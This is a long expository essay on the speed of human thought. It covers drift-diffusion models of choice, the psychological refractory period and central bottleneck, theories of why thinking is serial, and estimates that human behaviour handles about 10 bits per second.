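The argument puts a limit on how many operations can follow one another, but it does not explain why a response takes half a second when the brain can recognise an animal in less than a third of that. Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011) propose that each mental step involves massively parallel computation, which feeds a slow, serial process that selects what to do next. In their theory, selection takes time because it depends on competing groups of neurons accumulating evidence. The serial process might also explain why two tasks done at once interfere with each other.

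### Evidence builds up to a choice

The drift-diffusion model describes this build-up mathematically. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* explains that the model treats response time as the sum of the time to take in the stimulus, the time to decide and the time to move. The time to take in the stimulus and the time to move together make up the non-decision time.

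Imagine a screen of dots, most of which move at random while some drift to the left or right. A person has to say which way they drift. Any single glimpse is unreliable, so the brain adds up evidence over time until the total reaches one of two boundaries, one for "left" and one for "right". *Accounting for endogenous effects in decision-making with a non-linear diffusion decision model* writes the change in the total as

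dx = v dt + noise

where x is the evidence so far, dt is a very short interval and v is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence builds up towards the correct answer. A clear stimulus produces a high drift rate. The distance between the boundaries, *a*, reflects caution. As *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* notes, bringing the boundaries closer together makes responses faster but causes more errors.

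Because the unit of evidence is arbitrary, researchers can choose one in which noise alone would give the total a standard deviation of 1 after one second and √t after t seconds. Drift adds v × t over the same time. The ratio of drift to noise is therefore v√t, so making the evidence twice as reliable takes four times as long.

If the total starts halfway between the boundaries, then

mean decision time = (a / 2v) tanh(av / 2)

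accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−av))

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows. If a = 1.5 and v = 2, the mean decision time is 0.375 × tanh(1.5), or about 0.34 seconds, and the accuracy is 1 / (1 + e^(−3)), or about 95%. With 0.3 seconds of non-decision time, the average response takes 0.64 seconds.

Boundaries save time by letting a person stop early when the evidence happens to be clear. If the same person always watched the dots for a fixed period and then chose the likelier direction, they would need about 0.70 seconds to reach 95% accuracy, twice the average decision time with boundaries.

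In a simple version of the model, researchers can estimate a person's drift rate, boundary separation and non-decision time from their accuracy and the mean and variance of their response times. Two people with the same average response time can differ in all three parameters. The method can also help show whether older people respond later because evidence builds up more slowly or because they wait for more of it.

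Hick's law is also consistent with this account. With more options, noise is more likely to push a wrong one over its boundary. Keeping errors equally rare requires gathering more evidence, so the decision takes longer.

### What faster axons would save

To test how much conduction velocity matters in this example, assume that signals spend 50 of the 640 milliseconds travelling along axons. This assumption is plausible. Signals would take 20 milliseconds to travel along a metre of fast nerve between the brain and the hand at 50 metres per second, and in the other 30 milliseconds they could cover 15 centimetres of typical cortical axon at 5 metres per second.

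Doubling the conduction velocity would cut travel time from 50 milliseconds to 25 and the whole response from 640 milliseconds to about 615, a reduction of about 4%. If travel took 100 milliseconds, the reduction would be about 8%. The response would shorten by less than a quarter even if travel took up all of the non-decision time, which is impossible because eyes, synapses and muscles also need time.

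The table compares this with other changes to the same decision.

| Change | Mean decision time | Mean response time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a = 1.5, v = 2) | 0.34 s | 0.64 s | 95% |
| Axonal travel time halved | 0.34 s | 0.61 s | 95% |
| Boundary separation halved | 0.12 s | 0.42 s | 82% |
| Drift rate doubled, same noise | 0.19 s | 0.49 s | 99.8% |
| Drift and random variation both arrive twice as fast | 0.17 s | 0.47 s | 95% |

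Being less cautious saves almost nine times as much time as having faster axons, but the person then makes an error on nearly one trial in five. Clearer evidence can make a person both faster and more accurate.

### Why neurons may still set the pace

The test leaves the decision time unchanged, but that time also depends on neurons, because they have to accumulate the evidence. In 2002, the neuroscientist Xiao-Jing Wang published a simulation of a cortical circuit that could do this. It had two groups of neurons, each favouring a different answer. The neurons in a group excited one another, and each group suppressed the other through inhibitory cells. As evidence came in, activity built up gradually until one group won. Much of the slowness came from NMDA receptors, whose current takes on the order of 100 milliseconds to fade, compared with a few milliseconds for the fastest excitatory receptors.

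Feedback can stretch this time further. Suppose that activity in a group would fade with a time constant τ if the neurons had no connections with one another, and that feedback replaces a fraction w of the activity as it fades. The time constant of the whole group is then

τ / (1 − w)

With τ = 100 milliseconds and w = 0.8, the circuit's effective time constant, τ/(1 − w), is 500 milliseconds. The circuit can therefore add up evidence for longer than any of its parts can hold it.

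Axonal travel also slows this loop by delaying the feedback. If each trip takes d milliseconds, and d is short, the time constant becomes roughly (τ + wd) / (1 − w). For neurons a millimetre apart on slow axons, d is about 3.3 milliseconds. Halving d would shorten the circuit's time constant by only about 1%, or by about 10% with fast receptors and a τ of 10 milliseconds. Conduction velocity could therefore matter somewhat more than the 4% suggests if decisions depended on fast feedback, but in a circuit like Wang's the receptors matter far more.

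Wang's simulation shows that such a circuit can make decisions, and its activity resembled recordings from monkeys judging moving dots. The simulation does not prove that human decisions work this way, since different mechanisms can produce similar response times. A shorter time constant would not always be an improvement, because the circuit would decide sooner but also lose earlier evidence sooner and average out less of the noise.

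How much time a faster circuit could save therefore depends on where the noise comes from. If it comes from the neurons, faster neurons that supplied twice as many independent signals per second would bring the evidence to the same reliability in half the time, as in the last row of the table. If the noise is in the stimulus itself, as when dots move at random, a person has to wait for more dots to move, however fast the neurons are.

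## Why people do most thinking one step at a time

People can do some things at the same time, such as walking and talking. But hardly anyone can do long division while planning a shopping list, and even two very simple choices interfere with each other if they come close together. Without this limit, a brain that needs about half a second for each choice could still make many choices a second by working on several at once, as a production line does.

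### The psychological refractory period

In 1931, the psychologist Telford observed that people do worse on quick-response tasks as the time between trials shrinks, according to *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*. Psychologists call this effect the psychological refractory period. The name is similar to that of a neuron's refractory period, the pause after a spike, but the psychological delay lasts hundreds of milliseconds instead of one or two.

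*Parsing a Cognitive Task* (Sigman and Dehaene, 2005) describes a typical experiment with 32 people. Participants heard a tone and pressed a left-hand key to say whether it was high or low. They also saw a number and pressed a right-hand key to say whether it was above or below 45. Half of them got the tone first and half the number, with the second stimulus following 0 to 1,025 milliseconds after the first. The gap did not affect the time taken to respond to the first stimulus. The response to the second took longer as the gap shrank, and at short gaps each millisecond removed from the gap added about a millisecond to the response time.

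The standard explanation, which *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* credits to the psychologist Harold Pashler, divides each task into perception, choice and movement. When someone does two tasks at once, perception and movement in one can overlap with any part of the other, but only one choice can proceed at a time, which makes choice the central bottleneck.

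To see how the delay arises, suppose that each task takes 100 milliseconds of perception, 550 of choice and 80 of movement. Sigman and Dehaene estimated 550 milliseconds for choice in the easiest version of the number task, and 180 for perception and movement together. The split of the 180 and the use of the same figures for the tone are assumptions. The tone sounds at 0, and the person perceives it by 100 milliseconds, chooses a key by 650 and presses it at 730. The table shows what happens to the number, in milliseconds.

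| Gap between tone and number | Number perceived at | Choice about the number | Key pressed at | Response time for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 650 to 1,200 | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| 100 | 200 | 650 to 1,200 | 1,280 | 1,180 |
| 300 | 400 | 650 to 1,200 | 1,280 | 980 |
| 550 | 650 | 650 to 1,200 | 1,280 | 730 |
| 800 | 900 | 900 to 1,450 | 1,530 | 730 |

If the number appears up to 550 milliseconds after the tone, the person presses the key for it 1,280 milliseconds after the tone, so showing the number earlier only lengthens the time between its appearance and the key press.

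The wait occurs even when the two tasks use different senses and different parts of the body. In *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking* (Yue, Newton and Marois, 2025), people moved their eyes to one of eight places depending on a sound, and pressed one of eight keys depending on a colour. When the stimuli came 1,500 milliseconds apart, the later response took 1,072 milliseconds on average. When they came 300 milliseconds apart, it took 1,607 milliseconds, over half a second longer, while the earlier response slowed by only 32 milliseconds.

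### How researchers located the wait

Researchers find out which stage has to wait by making one stage longer and checking whether the response comes later. In the timeline with a 100-millisecond gap, suppose the number takes 70 milliseconds longer to read. The person then perceives it at 270 milliseconds instead of 200 but still can't start choosing a key until 650, so the response is no later. But a harder choice delays the response at every gap, because choosing starts only when the wait is over.

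Sigman and Dehaene changed the number task in three ways. They spelled the number out, picked one close to the comparison point of 45, or asked for two taps on the key instead of one. Dehaene had used the first two changes in his earlier digit task. The table gives the time that each change added.

| Change to the number task | Added to the tone response when the tone came second, short gaps | Added to the number response when the number came second, short gaps | The same, long gaps | Stage it lengthens |
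|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number spelled out | 87 ms | No significant change | 68 ms | Perception |
| Number close to 45 | 100 ms | 86 ms | 92 ms | Choice |
| Two taps | No significant change | 255 ms | 215 ms | Movement |

The extra reading time fell within the wait and so added no delay, as the model predicts. The extra tap made the number response much longer but did not delay the response to the tone, because the choice about the tone could begin while the finger was still moving. Only the closeness of the number had the effect the model predicts for a change to the choice.

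Closeness also affected how much response times varied. In a separate experiment with the number task alone, the extra tap added 249 milliseconds to the average response time but only about 1 millisecond to the standard deviation. Closeness added 41 milliseconds to the average and 19 to the standard deviation. Drift-diffusion models predict this extra variation when noisy evidence takes longer to reach a boundary. Sigman and Dehaene concluded that the build-up of evidence is the step that cannot overlap with the same step in another task.

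The durations are less certain than the order of the stages. Earlier EEG work that Sigman and Dehaene cite suggests that identifying a digit alone takes about 190 milliseconds, more than the 180 they give for perception and movement combined. A simple queue also doesn't predict that people would do each task more slowly when it came first, as they did even at the longest gap. The number task took 756 milliseconds when it came first and 678 when it came second, and the tone task took 720 and 518. Preparing to do two tasks in a set order may itself take time. In a follow-up, *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck* (2006), Sigman and Dehaene found evidence that people actively prepare for each task, in addition to the queue.

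Interference may also arise at stages other than choice. *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* notes that people can run into limits when they combine tasks, even if each task has only one possible response and so requires no choice.

### The queue in brain scans

Functional MRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, which unfold over seconds, so timing a delay of a few hundred milliseconds takes special methods. In 2006, Dux and colleagues scanned people doing two tasks 300 or 1,560 milliseconds apart. According to *Dissociated modulations of multivoxel activation patterns*, they identified a network of frontal lobe areas as the bottleneck. Their evidence was a slight delay in the peak of activity, according to *The Brain's Router*. But a later peak in an area's total activity does not show which task the area is working on at a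 given moment.

To tell the tasks apart, Yue and colleagues took a brain image every 199 milliseconds and trained software to recognise, from the pattern of activity, which of the eight sounds or colours a person was dealing with. They focused on a network of frontal and parietal areas that is active in many demanding tasks. Measured from its own stimulus, the pattern for the later task peaked there about 700 milliseconds later at the short gap than when people did that task alone. The pattern for the earlier task kept its usual timing. In the auditory cortex, the later task showed no such delay.

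These results support the idea that tasks queue at the choice stage, although the stages overlap more in the brain than in the timeline. Activity in motor areas lasted longer when people took longer to choose, so these areas seem to help select a movement as well as carry it out. The link between scans and behaviour was also modest. In people with longer delays, the pattern for the second task tended to start later (a correlation of 0.44), but not to peak later.

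### The attentional blink

When people try to identify two targets in a rapid stream of items, they often miss the later one if the two come close together. This is called the attentional blink. Slagter, Johnstone and colleagues (2010), in *Neural Competition for Conscious Representation across Time*, note that most theories attribute it to competition for conscious awareness but differ on the mechanism.

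*The Brain's Router* presents a computer model of serial processing in the cortex that links the attentional blink to the psychological refractory period. In the model, the later item waits in a short-lived sensory memory until the bottleneck is free. If nothing disturbs the memory, the response is only delayed. In a rapid stream, the next item overwrites the memory before the bottleneck is free, so the waiting item is missed. The simulations reproduce both effects, which makes a common cause plausible but does not rule out separate ones.

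### Why choices might have to wait

*Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* criticises refractory-period research for identifying which stage waits without explaining why it has to. According to the paper, hundreds of studies have assigned effects to stages without explaining what makes choosing easier to overload than perceiving.

The brain may have only one mechanism for choosing a response, a single channel that handles one task at a time. *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control* explains that, if so, shortening the gap between two signals should lengthen the reaction time to the second by exactly the same amount. The first response should not suffer, and neither instructions nor rewards should remove the delay. The timing results fit this theory well, but it is harder to explain the rare cases, cited by Sigman and Dehaene, in which people do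 two tasks together without doing either worse, for example after extensive training. They suggest that a highly trained stimulus may trigger its response directly, without a build-up of evidence. That would be consistent with a single channel, but researchers would then need an independent way to tell which tasks go through it.

**Shared capacity.** Two choices may instead proceed at the same time and share a limited capacity. *Cognitive control and meta-control in dual-task coordination* describes this type of model. If the tone and the number in the timeline appear together and each choice gets half the capacity, both choices take 1,100 milliseconds instead of 550, and the person presses both keys at 1,280 milliseconds. With a queue, the person presses the key for the tone at 730 milliseconds and the key for the number at 1,280. The two theories therefore differ only in when they predict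 the response to the tone.

In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the earlier response slowed by 32 milliseconds. If choosing took about 800 milliseconds in each task, splitting capacity equally would have slowed that response by about 500 milliseconds. A slowing of 32 milliseconds corresponds to giving the later task only about 6% of capacity while the choices overlap. Sharing models can accommodate this, since people may give nearly all their capacity to the task they have to answer first, but such an uneven split is almost the same as making the choices one at a time. A person finishes both tasks no sooner by sharing capacity than by taking turns.

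Perhaps people could make two choices at once but hold one back as a strategy. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* describes accounts of this kind, and the psychologists Meyer and Kieras developed the best-known one in the 1990s. Experimenters often tell participants to respond to the earlier stimulus first, and delaying the later choice is a safe way to obey. If this is why people delay, the delay should disappear when they have practised enough and have good reason to work in parallel. The cases in which trained people did two tasks at once without doing either worse support this view. Yue and colleagues cite experiments that count against it, in which people still made their choices one at a time when parallel work was more efficient and paid better. They also found no frontal or parietal areas that became active specifically when people had two tasks to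 manage. This finding is weaker evidence, because the same areas that perform the tasks could also schedule them.

**Interference between tasks.** In *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, the cognitive scientists Musslick and Cohen argue that people cannot do certain tasks together because the tasks use the same representations, which are patterns of activity that stand for things such as colours or shapes. This last explanation does not require a scarce resource.

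A network that can respond to an object's colour, shape or texture by speaking, pressing a key or pointing has nine possible tasks. It could use one representation of colour for all three kinds of response, and likewise for shape and texture. But if it named an object's colour while pressing a key for its shape, the two tasks would interfere, because colour signals would also reach the key press and shape signals would also reach speech. Doing one task at a time avoids this interference. If each task had its own representation instead, the network could do both at once without interference, but what it learned about colour in one task would not help with the others.

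### The price of learning quickly

Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, worked out when it is better for tasks to share representations. In their model, an agent earns one unit of reward for each task it performs correctly. With separate representations, it can do all the tasks in a trial at once. With shared ones, it learns faster but has to do the tasks one at a time, and the reward for each task is C less than for the one before.

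Suppose that half the trials contain one task and half contain two. Once the agent has learned the tasks, separate representations earn 1.5 units per trial on average and shared ones earn 1.5 − 0.5C. Let r be the number of correct responses that an agent with separate representations would make per task over the whole period, divided by the number for an agent with shared ones. Sharing is then worthwhile as long as

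C < 3(1 − r)

If an agent with shared representations masters the tasks after about 200 trials and one with separate representations after about 400, then over 1,000 trials they get roughly 800 and 600 trials of good performance. That makes r = 0.75, so sharing is better unless waiting reduces the second task's reward by more than three quarters. Over 10,000 trials r rises to 0.98, and sharing is better only if waiting reduces that reward by less than about 6%. An agent that will do the same tasks for a long time should therefore learn separate representations, while one that keeps meeting new tasks should share representations and do the tasks one at a time. In simulations where the agent had to estimate its own learning speed, Sagiv and colleagues found that it often chose quick learning even when separate representations would have earned more reward in the long run.

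The model assumes, based on earlier work with neural networks, that sharing speeds up learning. It shows that doing tasks one at a time can be a reasonable tradeoff for flexibility, but not that the human brain made this tradeoff.

If interference is why people do most thinking one step at a time, tasks should interfere more when they share more representations. This fits everyday experience, since people find it easier to talk while walking than while reading. The same could be true of thinking that involves no outward response. *The Neural Correlates of Problem States* reports that tasks interfere when each requires storing an intermediate result, such as 3x = 12 when solving 3x − 10 = 2.

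Yue and colleagues' experiment is harder for the interference account to explain, because its two tasks used different senses and different muscles and still produced a long delay. Defenders of the account can answer that the tasks overlap in the general-purpose network that handles unfamiliar rules, which both tasks did activate. But unless researchers can measure the overlap before they test for interference, they risk explaining every case of it after the fact.

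### Does the brain run out of neurons?

Zheng and Meister argue that the usual talk of bottlenecks explains nothing until someone identifies the neural resource that is in short supply. They doubt that neurons are that resource. Wang's simulated decision circuit needed only 2,000 neurons, and they estimate that hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Their figure for the density of visual cortex, 100,000 neurons in half a square millimetre, gives about 100 circuits per square millimetre, which is still plenty.

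They make the same point with harder tasks, which also need relatively few neurons. AlexNet, an artificial network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, has 650,000 units. If each unit counts as a neuron, that is equivalent to a few square millimetres of cortex. A fruit fly steers through the air, finds food, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons. The human prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe, has enough neurons for 5,000 flies. That implies about a billion neurons, enough for 500,000 copies of Wang's circuit.

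The brain's limited energy supply does not obviously explain why people do most thinking one step at a time. Lennie estimates that the brain has enough energy for one cortical neuron in 312 to fire strongly at any moment. Out of a billion neurons, that is about 3.2 million, enough to keep some 1,600 circuits of 2,000 neurons fully active.

The argument counts strongly against a shortage of neurons as the reason people think one step at a time, but much less against interference. A thousand decision circuits can make a thousand choices at once only if each has its own input and its own route to a response. If they all use the same representations, adding circuits does not stop their signals from mixing. Sagiv and colleagues cite simulations and mathematical work in which even modest overlap between tasks' representations sharply limits how many tasks a network can do at once, and enlarging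 the network raises that number very little.

Giving every task its own circuit could also use up neurons faster than Zheng and Meister's comparison suggests. If a person could link any of 1,000 kinds of stimulus to any of 1,000 kinds of response, they would have a million possible tasks. At 2,000 neurons per task, the circuits would need 2 billion neurons, twice as many as the prefrontal cortex has. Each circuit would also have to learn its task separately.

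Two of Zheng and Meister's puzzles look less strange in this light. They ask why chess players cannot examine several moves at once, and why people at a party cannot follow a hundred conversations. Two lines of play involve the same board, pieces and knowledge of chess, and two conversations need the same vocabulary. In both cases the tasks overlap almost completely.

Still, nobody has shown that shared representations are what make people handle tasks one at a time, and Zheng and Meister's question about what so many neurons are for remains open. They suggest that many may serve to switch between tasks. Making tea, for example, takes 45 brief subtasks, each with its own inputs and movements. Even a brain that does only one thing at a time might need many neurons to reconnect itself every second or so.

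### Thinking as a form of navigation

Zheng and Meister also propose an evolutionary reason why people think one step at a time. Early nervous systems probably served to steer an animal towards food or away from predators. An animal following a smell through water is in only one place, can sense only what is there and can make only one movement next, so it would have gained nothing from processing several routes at once. If human thought reuses the same brain systems to move through a space of ideas, it may have inherited the limit of following one path at a time.

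As evidence, Zheng and Meister point out that parts of the cerebellum, long associated with movement, take part in thinking and connect with the prefrontal cortex instead of the motor cortex. Competitors in memory contests also tend to remember long lists by imagining a walk through a familiar place and leaving the items along the way. Both observations suggest that thinking uses some of the brain's systems for movement and navigation. They do not show that this is why thought is serial, since spatial memory could also be useful to a mind that followed several paths at once. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that their proposal does not explain how neural circuits impose the limit. It could complement the interference account, because an animal with one body has to stop competing movements from mixing, and the same kind of control may now keep thoughts apart.

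In the more recent *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, Yang (2026) proposes that one system in the mind handles continuous quantities, such as the position of a moving ball, in parallel, while another handles discrete symbols, such as words, one at a time. He notes that different circuits build up evidence for eye movements and for reaching, so these decisions can run side by side. Yet Yue and colleagues found a queue between eye movements and key presses. The theory can accommodate this if arbitrary rules, such as "this colour means that finger", need the symbolic system. But it assumes that the symbolic system is serial, so it describes where the limit lies more than it explains why the limit exists.

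### What the queue does to the speed of thought

Whatever causes the queue, it makes the time spent choosing matter far more than the time spent perceiving or moving for how often a person can respond. Suppose that a person faces a steady supply of stimuli, with the same stage durations as in the timeline. While the person chooses one response, the previous movement can finish and the next stimulus can register, so the person responds every 550 milliseconds. If each stimulus appears only after the previous response, nothing overlaps and the person responds every 730 milliseconds.

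| Change | Responses per minute, next stimulus already there | Responses per minute, next stimulus appears after the response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 109 | 82 |
| Perception and movement twice as fast | 109 | 94 |
| Choice twice as fast | 218 | 132 |

These rates apply to unfamiliar rules. Practised skills such as typing can be much faster.

Slow parts matter most where steps cannot overlap. In serial thinking such as mental arithmetic, a person may have nothing to see or press between steps, so the pace depends almost entirely on how long each central step takes. If that step depends on a circuit like Wang's, faster axons would shorten it only slightly, because halving axonal delays reduces the circuit's time constant by only about 1% to 10%, depending on the receptors. If the time for each step fell in proportion, a person would complete 1% to 11% more steps in an hour.

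## How many bits per second a person can handle

A person who needs 550 milliseconds for each choice between two equally likely keys handles at most 1.8 bits per second. People do better at practised tasks with more options. Zheng and Meister collected measurements from typing, speech, video games, memory contests and laboratory tests, and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Their individual results range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, partly because of differences in how the bits are counted.

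### Typing, cubes and cards

An advanced typist copies 120 words per minute, or two words per second. With five characters to a word and about 1 bit per character, that gives

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Ten keystrokes could produce about 140 trillion different strings of letters, but almost none of them are English. In an interview with The Transmitter, Zheng and Meister put the number of strings the typist might plausibly type in the next second at about 1,000, close to 2¹⁰.

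Few people type this fast. Researchers in Finland analysed the typing of 168,000 volunteers and found an average of 51 words per minute, according to The New York Times (2024). By the same calculation, that is about 4 bits per second, so 10 bits per second is the rate of a skilled person working near their limit.

Finger movement might limit the typist's speed. To separate perception from movement, Zheng and Meister looked at blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so identifying one takes about 65 bits of information. In 2023, the American Tommy Cherry took in those 65 bits in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and then solved the cube in a little over 7 seconds. Zheng and Meister argue that if movement were the main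 limit, looking would take a much smaller share of the total time. Over both phases, Cherry handled 65 bits in 12.78 seconds, or about 5 bits per second.

Cherry also had to remember the cube, and storing information might be slower than perceiving it. People can reach similar rates in memory contests, even though they have to retain the information for much longer. In Speed Cards, contestants memorise the order of a shuffled deck and begin to recall it five minutes after first seeing it. A deck has 52! possible orders, or about 2²²⁶. The record holder in 2018 inspected the cards for 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. In another event, contestants study binary digits for five minutes. The record is 1,467 digits, or 4.9 bits per second. This rate may be so much lower partly because it is hard to keep up a fast pace for five minutes.

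### The range of measured rates

The table gives all the rates that Zheng and Meister list, in ascending order.

| Activity | Duration | Bits/s | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 min | 4.9 | 1,467 digits recalled |
| Choosing a response to a signal | Minutes | About 5 | Bits per choice and response time |
| Tetris, top players | Minutes | About 7 | Possible placements and pieces per second |
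| StarCraft, professionals | Minutes | 10 | Key presses, at 1 bit each |
| Typing English | Minutes to hours | 10 | 120 words per minute |
| Aiming movements in a laboratory | About 15 s | 10–12 | Speed and precision of arm movements |
| Blindfolded speedcubing | 12.78 s | 11.8 | 65 bits in 5.5 s of inspection |
| Listening to English | Minutes to hours | About 13 | 160 words per minute |
| Memorising cards | 12.74 s | 17.7 | 226 bits |
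| Reading English | Minutes | 28–45 | Letters taken in per pause of the eyes |
| Recognising drawn objects | 0.5 s | 30–50 | Objects named after a brief look |
| Speech in 17 languages | Under 1 min | 39 | Information density times speech rate |

Some of these figures are less reliable than others. For Tetris, Zheng and Meister assume that a player chooses among up to 36 equally likely placements, which is 5.2 bits, and places three to four pieces per second. That gives 16 to 21 bits per second, not 7. The true rate is probably lower than 16, because a good player would never consider most placements. For StarCraft, a battle game, 1,000 actions per minute at 1 bit each make 16.7 bits per second. Zheng and Meister give that figure in their appendix but list 10 in their table. They consider even 1 bit per action generous, since players press the same few keys repeatedly.

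The rate for simple choices depends on how much of the response time is counted. In the earlier illustration of Hick's law, a response takes a fixed 200 milliseconds plus 150 per bit. A choice among seven equally likely options takes 650 milliseconds and conveys 2.8 bits, or 4.3 bits per second. Excluding the fixed time raises the rate to 6.2 bits per second. The lower figure is the person's actual rate if each signal appears only after the previous response.

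Object recognition has the most doubtful estimate. In an experiment from 1956, 50 people saw 16 line drawings at once for half a second. Everyone recognised at least one object, most recognised two and one person recognised three. If each object is one of 1,000 common nouns, naming it conveys about 10 bits, so two objects in half a second come to 40 bits per second. (Zheng and Meister's text assigns 20 bits to each object, but their result requires 10.)

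This calculation divides by the time the drawings were visible rather than the time people needed to recognise them, and the brain keeps working after a picture disappears. By the same method, the participants who detected animals in photographs shown for 20 milliseconds would have handled up to 50 bits per second, although even the earliest reliable hand responses in such tasks take about 260 milliseconds. If recognising two drawn objects took a full second, the rate would be 20 bits per second.

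Photographic memory, if it existed, would be a clearer exception. A 1970 report described a person who could memorise an image of 100 by 100 random dots in two minutes and combine it mentally with a second image seen on another day. That would require taking in more than 80 bits per second. Zheng and Meister doubt the report because no one has published a confirmation. They also consider an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. Even if he correctly placed 1,000 buildings after a 45-minute flight, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, he would have taken in only about 4 bits per second.

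### How much information words carry

The table gives 13 bits per second for listening and 39 for speech, even though a listener takes in what a speaker says. The estimates differ mostly because they treat predictability differently. The listening rate is based on 160 words per minute, a comfortable pace for a presentation, at 1 bit per character. The speech rate comes from recordings in 17 languages, and it is similar across them because languages with faster speech pack less information into each syllable. However, the speech estimate does not correct for much of the redundancy in language, and Zheng and Meister acknowledge that the true rate is lower.

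The reading figure is also too high for ordinary reading. A reader's eyes pause for 200 to 250 milliseconds at a time, and Zheng and Meister assume that each pause covers seven to nine new letters. That makes 28 to 45 letters per second, or 336 to 540 words per minute, but it leaves no time for moving the eyes or looking back at earlier words. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite a typical speed of 238 words per minute for non-fiction. That is about 20 characters per second, or 20 bits per second at one bit per character. Zheng and Meister themselves say that speed readers triple their rate to reach 700 words per minute, at some cost in comprehension, which implies a similar starting speed.

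The number of bits per character matters even more than the reading speed:

| How one counts a character | Bits per character | Rate at 238 words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| As a computer commonly stores it | 8 | 159 bits/s |
| As one of 26 letters and a space, all equally likely | 4.75 | 94 bits/s |
| As part of predictable English | About 1 | 20 bits/s |

*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) calculates that language at four words per second carries 190 bits per second, assuming six characters per word and eight bits per character. At one bit per character, the same words would carry 24 bits per second.

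The lowest count is the most sensible measure of what a person handles, because people make use of predictability. A typist who handled a fixed 10 bits per second should be able to type about two random letters per second, since each carries 4.7 bits. Zheng and Meister report that typists slow down sharply on random letters but don't give the speed, so their example supports the general idea but doesn't test the 10-bit figure.

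An average of 1 bit per character is wrong for many texts. A legal form full of stock phrases carries less, and a list of unfamiliar names carries more. The entropy also depends on the reader, because an expert can predict more of a technical article than a beginner can. Assuming 1 bit per character throughout, the rate is 10 bits per second for advanced typing, 13 for listening and 20 for reading.

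### What the senses and single neurons can carry

These rates are tiny compared with what the senses can take in. Zheng and Meister estimate the capacity of the cones, the cells in the eye that provide daylight vision. A cone's voltage varies over a range of about 100 millivolts, with about 1 millivolt of noise, and can change about 20 times per second. Shannon's theory gives the capacity of such a channel as approximately

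20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits/s

The 6 million cones in one eye could transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this sensory input to 1 billion bits per second and compare it with the 10 bits per second they estimate for human behaviour, a ratio of 100 million to one.

That ratio compares the most the eye could carry with what a person actually handles. Neighbouring cones usually receive similar light, and most scenes change slowly, so the cones rarely send close to their full capacity. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate, scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas, that the human eye outputs about 10 million bits per second. By that figure, a person who handles 10 bits per second uses one bit in a million, and a person who handles 40 uses one in 250,000. The gap is therefore uncertain by a factor of several hundred, but it is large by any reasonable estimate.

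At about 2 bits per spike, a single neuron that fires five times per second transmits 10 bits per second, as much as the advanced typist. If Lennie's estimate of 0.16 spikes per second is right, the average cortical neuron transmits only about 0.3 bits per second. A billion such neurons, roughly the number in the prefrontal cortex, could still transmit 300 million bits per second if their signals were independent. Neurons that share inputs send partly redundant signals, but the redundancy would have to reduce the total by a factor of 30 million to bring it down to 10 bits per second.

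Zheng and Meister find it implausible that the brain needs this excess to average over many unreliable neurons. An axon in the optic nerve can signal the arrival of a visual feature to within a millisecond. In monkeys, a single neuron deep in the cortex can distinguish two visual stimuli as precisely as the whole animal. The brain also doesn't seem to keep many spare copies of its neurons, since a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of the visual field.

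A similar gap may exist in insects. Zheng and Meister used published measurements of how a tethered fly tries to turn when its surroundings rotate, and calculated that the fly's behaviour carried 0.62 bits per second of information about the rotation. A single neuron in the fly's visual system carries about 100 times as much. The measurements covered only one kind of movement, and a fly in free flight may do better.

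The gap between the information rates of the senses and of behaviour is the strongest evidence that human thought is not limited by how much information neurons can carry. The typist would have no obvious use for axons that could carry twice as many bits. But the gap does not show that faster neurons would be useless, because a slow serial process can leave nearly all of its channels idle. Suppose that a person makes one choice every half second and each choice settles 5 bits, which gives 10 bits per second. Doubling the capacity of the connections would not change that rate, but halving the time for each choice would double it.

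### What the bits leave out

Rates in bits per second measure the part of behaviour that matters to a task. In symbols, the information is

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

where H(A) is the entropy of a person's actions and H(A|C) is the entropy that remains once one knows the task and everything that led up to the action. If the person makes no mistakes, the context fully determines the right action and the second term is zero. Mistakes reduce the information quickly. Someone who chooses between two equally likely keys and presses the wrong one 10% of the time conveys 0.53 bits per choice, not 0.9, because no one can tell which of the presses are wrong.

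The formula does not count the thinking behind an action. A chess player who spends two minutes choosing among 32 equally likely moves produces 5 bits, or 0.04 bits per second. If they think for twice as long and find a better move, their rate falls by half. In mental arithmetic, the answer adds no information to the question, however many steps it took to work out. Ten bits per second is therefore a limit on how fast people turn information into chosen actions, and a poor measure of how much computation the brain does along the way.

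It is also unclear whether the limit is a single fixed number. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them. They estimated from the changes in accuracy that cognitive control, which selects and prioritises information, has a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second, lower than any rate in Zheng and Meister's table. Practised skills such as typing may rely less on cognitive control.

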